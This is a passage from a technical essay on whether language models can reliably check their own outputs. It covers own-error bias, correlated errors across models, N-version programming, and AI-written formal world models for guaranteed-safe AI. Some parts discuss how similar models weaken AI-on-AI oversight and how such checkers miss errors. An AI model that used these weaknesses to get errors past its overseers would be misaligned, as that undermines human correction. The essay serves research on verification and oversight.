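| 20% | 37% | 68% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |

In the earlier example of a generate-and-test loop, a false acceptance rate of 20% made a quarter of the accepted answers wrong. At false acceptance rates of 37% to 68%, between 38% and 53% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

These conversions apply to a single question, because the regression compares verdicts on the same question. The average difference over questions of varying difficulty is usually smaller. In a separate sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers 6 to 36 percentage points more often than they accepted other models' wrong answers, about 18 points on average.

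The models also favoured their own right answers, by about 10 points on average. Because the gap was 7 points larger for wrong answers, Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for their own output doesn't fully explain the effect. The evidence is modest, since the 95% interval for the 7-point difference runs from 2 to 12 points, and when they compared odds instead of percentage points, the difference was not statistically significant for any single model.

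Missing knowledge probably accounts for much of the effect. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. The new answer was right only 8% of the time, and 76% of the time it repeated the first error or was compatible with it. An impartial checker that solved each question again and accepted any answer matching its own would therefore accept about 76% of its own errors. If its answers matched other models' errors 40% of the time, it would accept 40% of those, giving an odds ratio of 4.8 without any favouritism.

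The models were also lenient in general, accepting more than 70% of their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues also tested five of the six models on everyday images, where they were less lenient by 22 to 34 points. Medical images have no formal rules, and the models were small, so the odds ratios may be quite different for a strong model that checks plans or programs.

### The nearest measurements on formal tasks

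Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closest to measuring the own-error effect on formal outputs. Their nine tasks include Sudoku, matrix multiplication and finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, all of which a program can mark exactly. They had 21 models check answers from themselves, from other models in the same family (such as a larger and a smaller Llama 3) and from other families. The models that solved the tasks best were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

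Lu and colleagues also calculated how much a checker could improve a solver's accuracy in a generate-and-test loop. The improvement was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from another model family. It also shrank as the two models' answers became more similar.

Part of this pattern would appear even if models caught their own errors as well as they catch those of others. A strong model that checks other families mostly checks weaker models, which have more room to improve. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones adds 35 points to the accuracy of a solver that is right 40% of the time, but only about 8 points if the solver is right 90% of the time. Reasoning models may also gain little from checking themselves because they have already done so. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models'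 answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The averages also combine the formal tasks with general-knowledge questions, and they do not adjust for how hard each model's errors are to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test in which models judge solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, shows why that adjustment matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors seem to be hard for any checker to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 was lenient in general, calling nearly every solution correct regardless of which model wrote it. These results can be explained without models favouring their own solutions, although Gemini did accept 93% of its own correct solutions and only 85% of GPT-5's.

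Researchers could run the regression by Jin and colleagues on Blocksworld plans, using VAL to determine whether each plan is valid. This would estimate the own-error effect on a formal task, and the test could include strong models.

### A new session with the same model

The easiest way to separate the checker from the author is to run the check in a new session, where the checker sees the finished output but not the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Song inserted five errors into each one and had the same model review them under four conditions. In the scores below, given as percentages, precision is the share of reported faults that were real, recall is the share of inserted errors that the review found, and F1 combines the two.

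| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, output only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, output and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The review in a new session scored only 1.5 points higher than a single review in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage based on the first of three runs, but Song later withdrew that claim. Song also excluded one run of the same-session reviews because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the advantage would have been statistically significant. A new session did do better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), so a user who wants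 two reviews should probably open a new session for the second.

Every review found less than 30% of the errors. Song had inserted the errors, so the experiment measures how much the earlier conversation biases a reviewer, not whether the model can find errors it made itself. A new session should help most when the conversation itself misleads the checker, as when models wrote worse tests after seeing their own faulty code. It doesn't remove the own-error effect, which Jin and colleagues found even though every verdict came from a new session.

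Jin and colleagues improved a model's checking without changing the model, by giving it a narrower question. After the model accepts an answer, their method, MirageCheck, has it answer the original question again without seeing the accepted answer. If the two answers differ, the model writes a neutral question about the visual detail that would decide between them. In a new session, it looks at the image and answers only that question. A last step matches the observation to one of the two answers without showing which came first. On average, this lowered the false acceptance rate from 73% to 40%. Balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight and is 50% for a checker that guesses, rose from 55.5% to 61.2%.

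MirageCheck is still a weak checker. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary checking and stayed about the same, at 41.3%, with MirageCheck. MirageCheck also needs the second answer to differ from the first, but the models usually repeated their errors.

### A different model

The share of wrong outputs that two checkers both miss is the first checker's miss rate times the second's miss rate on the outputs the first missed. If each misses 10% of errors and their failures are independent, both miss only 1%. If the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed, both miss 6%. So a second checker's value depends more on how it does on the first one's failures than on its average error rate. In the study of Lean translations, a second judge from another company rejected almost none of the translations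 that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of models, drawn from hundreds, choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a question with four options, models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9%, although neither company has announced any connection between them. Models that shared characteristics made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for other factors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which introduces a measure of similarity between models called CAPA, warns that such similarity makes one model less effective at overseeing another.

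A majority vote among models can fail for the same reason. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

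These numbers measure similarity between answers. A checker that looks up each precondition in a plan could still catch an error that it would have made as a planner. The numbers apply most directly to a checker that solves the problem again and compares answers, which is often all a model can do when there are no rules to check against.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority output. The method assumes that independently written programs fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

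*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. It ran 27 versions, written at two universities, on a million test inputs each. The versions were individually very reliable, but more than one of them failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. The paper's conclusion, as quoted by the embedded-systems writer Ganssle, rejects the independence model at the 99% confidence level, but only for the particular problem that the programmers solved. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults behind the joint failures.

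Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They complained that some critics had made inaccurate statements about what they had done and written, and said their subject was a single hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Extra versions can still be useful if that hypothesis is false. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and a tenth of each version's failures coincide with those of each other version, at least two fail together on up to three inputs in ten thousand. That is up to a hundred times more often than independence predicts, but still less often than a single version fails.

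Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing can show that failures are independent at the very low failure rates critical systems need. A more favourable experiment would therefore not have settled the question for those systems.

N-version programming has returned because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Different people wrote the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, whereas programs from one model share its training, and even different models may share errors. All versions also share any mistake in the specification, such as the misread shipping rule.

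### Checking only the salient conditions

One possible reason why different models miss the same errors is that they check the most prominent part of an output and skip the rest. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) call this salient-constraint checking in *When Verification Fails*, which tests models on whether scientific claims follow from given evidence. If the claim is that a drug reduced pain and that the reduction was greatest in patients over 65, a single sentence in the trial report might support the first half, while checking the second requires comparing several rows of a table. A careful checker accepts the claim only if the evidence supports both halves, but one that checks only the most prominent part finds the sentence about pain and accepts the whole claim.

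Existing tests can't distinguish the two procedures because the false claims in them usually change the prominent detail, such as a number or the direction of a trend. Liu, Rao and colleagues therefore built false claims whose prominent part is true and whose error can be found only by combining several pieces of evidence. The table gives percentages for claims about charts.

| Model | Accepts a false claim with a prominent error | Accepts a false claim with a hidden error | Rejects a true claim |
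|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.5 | 12.3 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 47.4 |
| o4-mini | 12.2 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.7 | 39.4 | 24.4 |

In one study, all eight commercial models accepted more false claims about charts, tables and clinical trial reports when the errors were hidden. The models that resisted these errors best also rejected the most true claims, so they seem to have been stricter rather than better at finding errors. When the researchers told Gemini to list every part of a claim and accept the claim only if the evidence supported each part, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones.

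The models usually had the relevant facts but failed to combine them. Explaining how the facts fit together helped consistently, but supplying the individual facts from the evidence did not. Liu, Rao and colleagues suspect that models learn from scientific text to judge a claim by its prominent part, because in such text that part is almost always a good guide to the rest. They also trained Qwen3-8B on examples with hidden errors, but this mostly made the model reject more claims.

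In a small test from the same paper, GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own answers to 200 competition mathematics problems and 200 graduate-level science questions. Only about a quarter of its rejections identified the actual error. Telling it to check every condition raised that share by 2 to 3 percentage points. These results fit the proposed explanation but support it only weakly, since a model could also miss an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

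Similar omissions appear in code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines how six models, working as agents, tested programs that simulate how structures respond to loads. In failed submissions, the tests often left out relevant shapes, types of load or outputs, or relied on general checks that a wrong simulation could also pass. The test conditions themselves were too loose to catch a meaningful numerical error in only 11 cases (4.4%). When VAL checks a plan, it avoids such omissions by looking up every precondition that the domain lists.

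## One system as both builder and checker of a formal model

VAL can check every precondition that a planning domain lists, but somebody has to write the domain first. Some AI safety researchers propose that AI systems should write formal world models of large systems, such as road traffic or a power grid, and that people should use these models to prove other AI systems safe. Any mistake in such a model could carry over into the proofs, so it matters a great deal whether people can trust the system that wrote the model to check it as well.

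### The guaranteed-safe proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers may miss a serious fault. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

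One example is a self-driving car. Its specification is a ranked set of rules, and its world model covers the rest of the car, other road users, the road layout and the weather. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system acts if they don't.

As with Lean, a small program can check a finished proof, so the guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification.

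Engineers can write a world model by hand for a setting they understand well, such as the controls of an aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will always work for systems that interact with the economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Among other options, they suggest that language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which uses chance to represent uncertainty. The safety this offers depends on how thoroughly people audit the program. On their scale from 0 (no world model) to 5, a machine-written world model that human experts have fully audited reaches level 3. Under the proposal, AI systems could also write parts of a specification, criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two candidates differ, while people do the final audit.

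The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI that grew out of the same ideas. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to have the most capable AI systems help experts write mathematical models of complex real-world systems. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. ARIA also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027.

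ARIA's programme funds tools meant to let fleets of AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs. ARIA expects its theory teams to deliver a dissertation-length definition of the languages for all three. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to audit carefully. The programme therefore funds ways to show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee a much larger fleet. Ammann acknowledges that the gain from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

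### Language models that write planning domains

Planning domains are the best-studied example of formal world models written by language models. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write PDDL for 41 actions in three domains (a household robot, package delivery and changing tyres). Graduate students who knew PDDL then made 59 corrections, about one for every seven parameters and conditions in the finished domains. GPT-3.5 made more than 350 errors.

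Only three of GPT-4's errors were syntax errors, which a PDDL validator can find. The other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. For example, when GPT-4 described how the robot picks up an object, it left out the condition that nothing is stacked on top, although its stacking action already included a way to express this. People had to point out the factual errors. GPT-4 fixed all 56 after 59 messages in plain English, but twice introduced a new error.

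With the corrected domains, a classical planner solved 95% of the household tasks and all the delivery tasks, and the few failures came from translating the user's goal into PDDL. When GPT-4 planned alone, it solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. So in 2023 GPT-4 was much more useful for writing domains than for planning, provided that people corrected the domains.

*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* replaces the human corrections with automatic feedback. Three language models wrote eight domains from English descriptions, 20 times each. One kind of feedback listed any correct plans that failed when VAL replayed them in the generated domain. The other was a message sent to the language model when a plan in the generated domain skipped a landmark. A landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in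 every correct plan.

The score for a generated domain is

The score averages the share of the true domain's plans that work in the generated domain and the share of the generated domain's plans that work in the true domain.

The first share drops when the generated domain is too strict, and the second drops when it is too permissive. The table compares runs without feedback to the best result from any of six feedback methods. "Perfect" means a score of 100%. Each model had 160 runs.

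| Language model | Average score, no feedback | Average score, best feedback | Perfect runs, no feedback | Perfect runs, best feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat model | 44% | 51% | 13 | 22 |
| GPT-5-nano | 46% | 66% | 30 | 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 72% | 17 | 35 |

Feedback clearly helped, but even the best method produced a perfect domain in fewer than a third of runs. No method got more than six perfect versions of Blocksworld in 20 runs, although Blocksworld is probably the most familiar domain in planning. A perfect score doesn't prove that a domain is correct, because it rests on five test problems with at most 100 plans each. Two of the three language models were small versions of GPT-5, and stronger ones would presumably do better. The plans and landmarks used as feedback came from the true domain, which somebody writing a new world model doesn't have.

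### Errors that a planner cannot reveal

When there is no true domain to compare against, feedback usually comes from a planner. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, sort the errors in generated planning models into four groups: software cannot read the output, the planner cannot load it, the planner finds no plan, or the planner finds a plan for the wrong task, which is the only one of the four that produces no error message.

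In one study, Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to formalize 2,270 problems. Software could read 757 of the results, and the planner could load 461 and found plans for 401. It is unknown how many of those 401 formalizations described the intended task. Comparing the plans with a known solution doesn't answer this, because a correct formalization can lead to a different plan and a wrong one can lead to the same plan by coincidence.

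A planner reveals some omissions. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the correct domain and had them write only the problem, meaning the objects, initial state and goal. In one delivery problem, the language model left out the road between two places, so no truck could make the trip. The planner reported failure, and the language model added the road. If its error had been to invent a road, the loop would have stopped without correcting it, because the loop ends as soon as the planner finds a plan. For one small model, training had already raised the share of readable problems that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the loop raised it only to 80.7%.

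*CVE2AP* (2026), a method for writing attack paths in PDDL, also uses a planner to find syntax errors and unsolvable problems, but leaves feedback on meaning to future work. Such feedback is difficult partly because existing measures of meaning return a verdict or a score without identifying the part that needs correcting.

The damaged Blocksworld domain, which lacks the empty-hand condition, shows how much the kind of feedback matters. Every correct plan still works in it, so replaying correct plans does not reveal the error. Checking landmarks reveals it on some problems. Suppose block A is on block B, and the goal is to put B on C. Every correct plan must put A down, so that step is a landmark. In the damaged domain, the robot can lift A, pick up B while still holding A, and stack B on C. That plan never puts A down, so it fails the landmark check.

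If all three blocks start on the table and the goal is the tower A on B on C, the damaged domain allows the plan "pick up B, pick up A, stack B on C, stack A on B". This plan has the same four actions as the correct one in a different order, so it passes the landmark check. Running it in the true domain would reveal the error at the second step.

### The argument against one system doing both jobs

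The case for separating the builder from the checker rests on five premises.

1. The builder of a world model makes some errors.
2. When it checks its own work, it misses some of them.
3. It misses more of them than an independent checker would.
4. Sound tools don't catch the rest, because they check whether something obeys the world model and not whether the world model is right.
5. An error in the world model spoils every proof that relies on it.

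If all five hold, a proof gives less assurance when the same system built and checked the world model. The evidence for them concerns unintentional mistakes, not a system that is trying to get an error past its checker.

The planning experiments support the claim that builders make errors, though stronger language models may make far fewer. Of the 54 Lean translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that an older judge rejected, a later review found translation errors in only four. But better language models will also write longer world models. With an error rate of 0.1% per clause, a world model of 1,000 clauses has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, almost the same as one of 50 clauses with an error rate of 2%. Textbook theorems are also unusually precise sources, whereas some of a factory's or hospital's rules may be unwritten and known only to the people who work there. According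 to *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), writing a domain with a language model still requires human experts.

How often a builder misses errors in its own work varies widely. GPT-4 accepted 38% of its own wrong Blocksworld plans, while GPT-5.2 missed roughly one in ten of its own wrong Lean translations. Training can improve checking, but a grader for world models would need expert labels, as the proof graders did. A checker of world models also has to find every error, and GPT-6 Astra did so in only about a third of unfaithful Lean translations. Self-checks miss some errors, but nobody knows what share they miss in world models.

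The evidence is weakest on how self-checking compares with using an independent checker. Models accept more of their own errors in medical image questions, and they gained least from checking themselves on a mixture of formal and general tasks, but neither result comes from planning domains or other world models. Checking can also be separated from building fairly easily. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), one agent writes the planning domain and another judges the resulting plans. The second agent sees the English description but not the generated domain, so the formal text can't mislead it. In a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, it can notice that a plan moves a ring from underneath another. It would probably also notice a robot lifting two blocks if the description said the robot can hold only one, but it might well miss the error if the description left out that rule. It can only judge errors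 that affect the plans it sees.

Replacing the builder with another language model or a person doesn't guarantee independence either. Different language models often share errors, and pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of a set of disputed Lean translations. If "independent" means that the checker's failures don't coincide with the builder's, the premise is true of an equally skilled checker almost by definition, but such a checker is hard to find. Skill matters too. Suppose the builder catches 90% of its errors, and an independent but less skilled checker catches 30%. Alone, the builder leaves 10% of the errors and the other checker leaves 70%, while together they leave 7%. This is a reason to add a second checker and keep the builder's own checks.

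The claim about sound tools is correct when they receive only what the builder wrote, but with information from elsewhere the same tools can test a planning domain. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) gave language models faulty domains together with plans that should work and plans that should fail. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.87, against 0.49 for an established symbolic method. But the model's repaired domains passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% on one domain. A program can run the tests and report these failures no matter which system wrote the repair.

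Dalrymple and colleagues propose a training loop that relies more on the tools. One language model translates mathematics into a formal language, and another tries to prove the translated statements. If a statement is provable and helps to prove others, as its informal counterpart does, the loop treats the translation as correct and trains on it. Provability is weak evidence of a correct translation, because all three wrong versions of the rearrangement theorem have proofs. Testing for usefulness would probably remove some bad translations, but a theorem about series without negative terms is also useful.

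The last premise is too strong. A proof that uses ten clauses of a 50-clause world model is unaffected by errors in the other 40. If each clause independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is an 82% chance that all ten are right, compared with 36% for all 50.

It also matters whether an error makes the world model too permissive or too restrictive. A safety proof covers every behaviour that the world model allows. If the model wrongly lets a robot hold two blocks, the proof covers behaviour that can't happen and still applies to the real robot, although the verifier may fail to certify a safe system. If the model instead leaves out the possibility that a block slips from the gripper, the proof doesn't cover something that does happen. For planning, the permissive error is the more serious one, because it produces plans that fail.

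Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to allow for more than can happen, where feasible. Following this advice makes many of the builder's errors harmless, but not all. If the model overstates the power of a car's brakes, it replaces a real outcome with a false one, and a proof that relies on the false outcome is worthless. When several systems rely on the same world model, they share its errors, although people then need to correct each error only once.

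### A calculation with 50 clauses

As an illustration, suppose a world model has 50 clauses, each a single precondition, effect or rule, and the builder independently gets each one wrong with probability 2%. The chance that the whole model has no errors is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36%. If a check catches 80% of the errors and the builder repairs those correctly, the error rate per clause drops to 0.4%. The value of a second check depends on how many of the remaining errors it catches.

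| Checks | Error rate per clause | Chance of an error-free world model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 36% |
| One check that catches 80% | 0.4% | 82% |
| A second check that misses the same errors | 0.4% | 82% |
| A second check that catches half of the rest | 0.2% | 90% |
| A second, independent check that catches 80% | 0.08% | 96% |

Dalrymple and colleagues use a formula of the same form. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the world model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a guarantee can include uncertainty about the model, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a fair reply, but the uncertainty can easily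 dominate the result. If the world model has an 82% chance of being error-free, a proof that failure in it is a one-in-a-million event supports a guarantee of only about 82%.

Guan and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 made errors at a rate of about 14% per parameter or condition. At that rate, an unchecked world model of 50 clauses would almost never be error-free. A check that catches 80% of errors would raise the chance of an error-free model to about 25%, and a second, equally effective independent check would raise it to about 76%. These estimates are pessimistic even for GPT-4, because some of the errors were minor.

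Assuming that clauses fail independently is also pessimistic, because one misunderstanding can cause errors in several clauses. For the same average error rate, grouped errors leave more world models error-free. If clauses always failed in groups of five, there would be ten groups, and 82% of unchecked world models would be error-free.

False alarms can lead the builder to break correct clauses. A checker that wrongly rejects 10% of correct clauses would flag an average of about five correct clauses and 0.8 wrong ones in each world model. If the builder breaks one in 20 of the correct clauses it rewrites, the chance of an error-free world model after the first check is 64% instead of 82%.

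### Checks on a world model

Several kinds of check can find errors in a world model. The table compares how much each depends on the builder and whether it would find the missing empty-hand condition in Blocksworld.

| Check | What it catches | Missing empty-hand condition | Independent of the builder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: search for states that break a stated rule | Clauses that contradict the rule | Found, if someone states that a hand is never both full and empty | Only if somebody else states the rules |
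| Non-vacuity: confirm that the assumptions can hold and every action can occur | Impossible assumptions, actions that nobody can use | Not found | Largely, because a program can do it |
| Comparison with recorded behaviour | Clauses that rule out what happened, or allow what failed | Found only if the records include a failed attempt to lift a second block | Yes, if the records come from the world |
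| Mutation: change a clause and see whether any test notices | Clauses that no test covers | Not found by deleting clauses, since this one is already absent | Only if the tests are |
| Separate formalization: compare with a second version from the same source | Errors in one version but not the other | Found, if the second author included it | As far as the two authors' errors differ |
| Expert reading | Potentially any error, including omissions | Found, if the expert notices that it is absent | Yes, if the expert reads the formal text itself |

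Recorded behaviour is the only entry that adds new facts about the world without a person's judgement. But records mostly show what people normally do, so they may contain few failed attempts and no rare accidents. The model can also be compared with new observations after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitoring in their self-driving example, and Ammann lists it among the tools that ARIA wants, for noticing when observations no longer fit the world model.

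Mutation testing evaluates the other checks more than the world model. If deleting the empty-hand condition from a correct domain changes no test result, the tests would also have missed the error in a domain that lacked the condition from the start.

An expert's check of a formal model depends on the text the expert reads. Guan and colleagues suggest that a language model translate PDDL into English for users who don't know the language. If the same system wrote the PDDL, its translation may describe the intended conditions instead of those in the clauses, and the reader may approve a condition that the PDDL lacks. A fixed program that turns each clause into a sentence would avoid this, though the text would be tedious and the reader would still have to notice any missing conditions.

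Having two authors formalize a task separately can make the expert's job much smaller. The two-way score for planning domains normally compares a generated domain with the true one, but it can also compare two domains written by different authors. Both domains have to use the same action names, as they did in that experiment, because correct formalizations can otherwise divide the task in different ways. If a plan works in one domain and fails in the other, at least one of them is wrong, and the expert can judge that plan instead of reading either domain in full. For the damaged Blocksworld domain, the program would present the plan "pick up red, pick up blue", and the expert would only have to know whether the gripper can hold two blocks.
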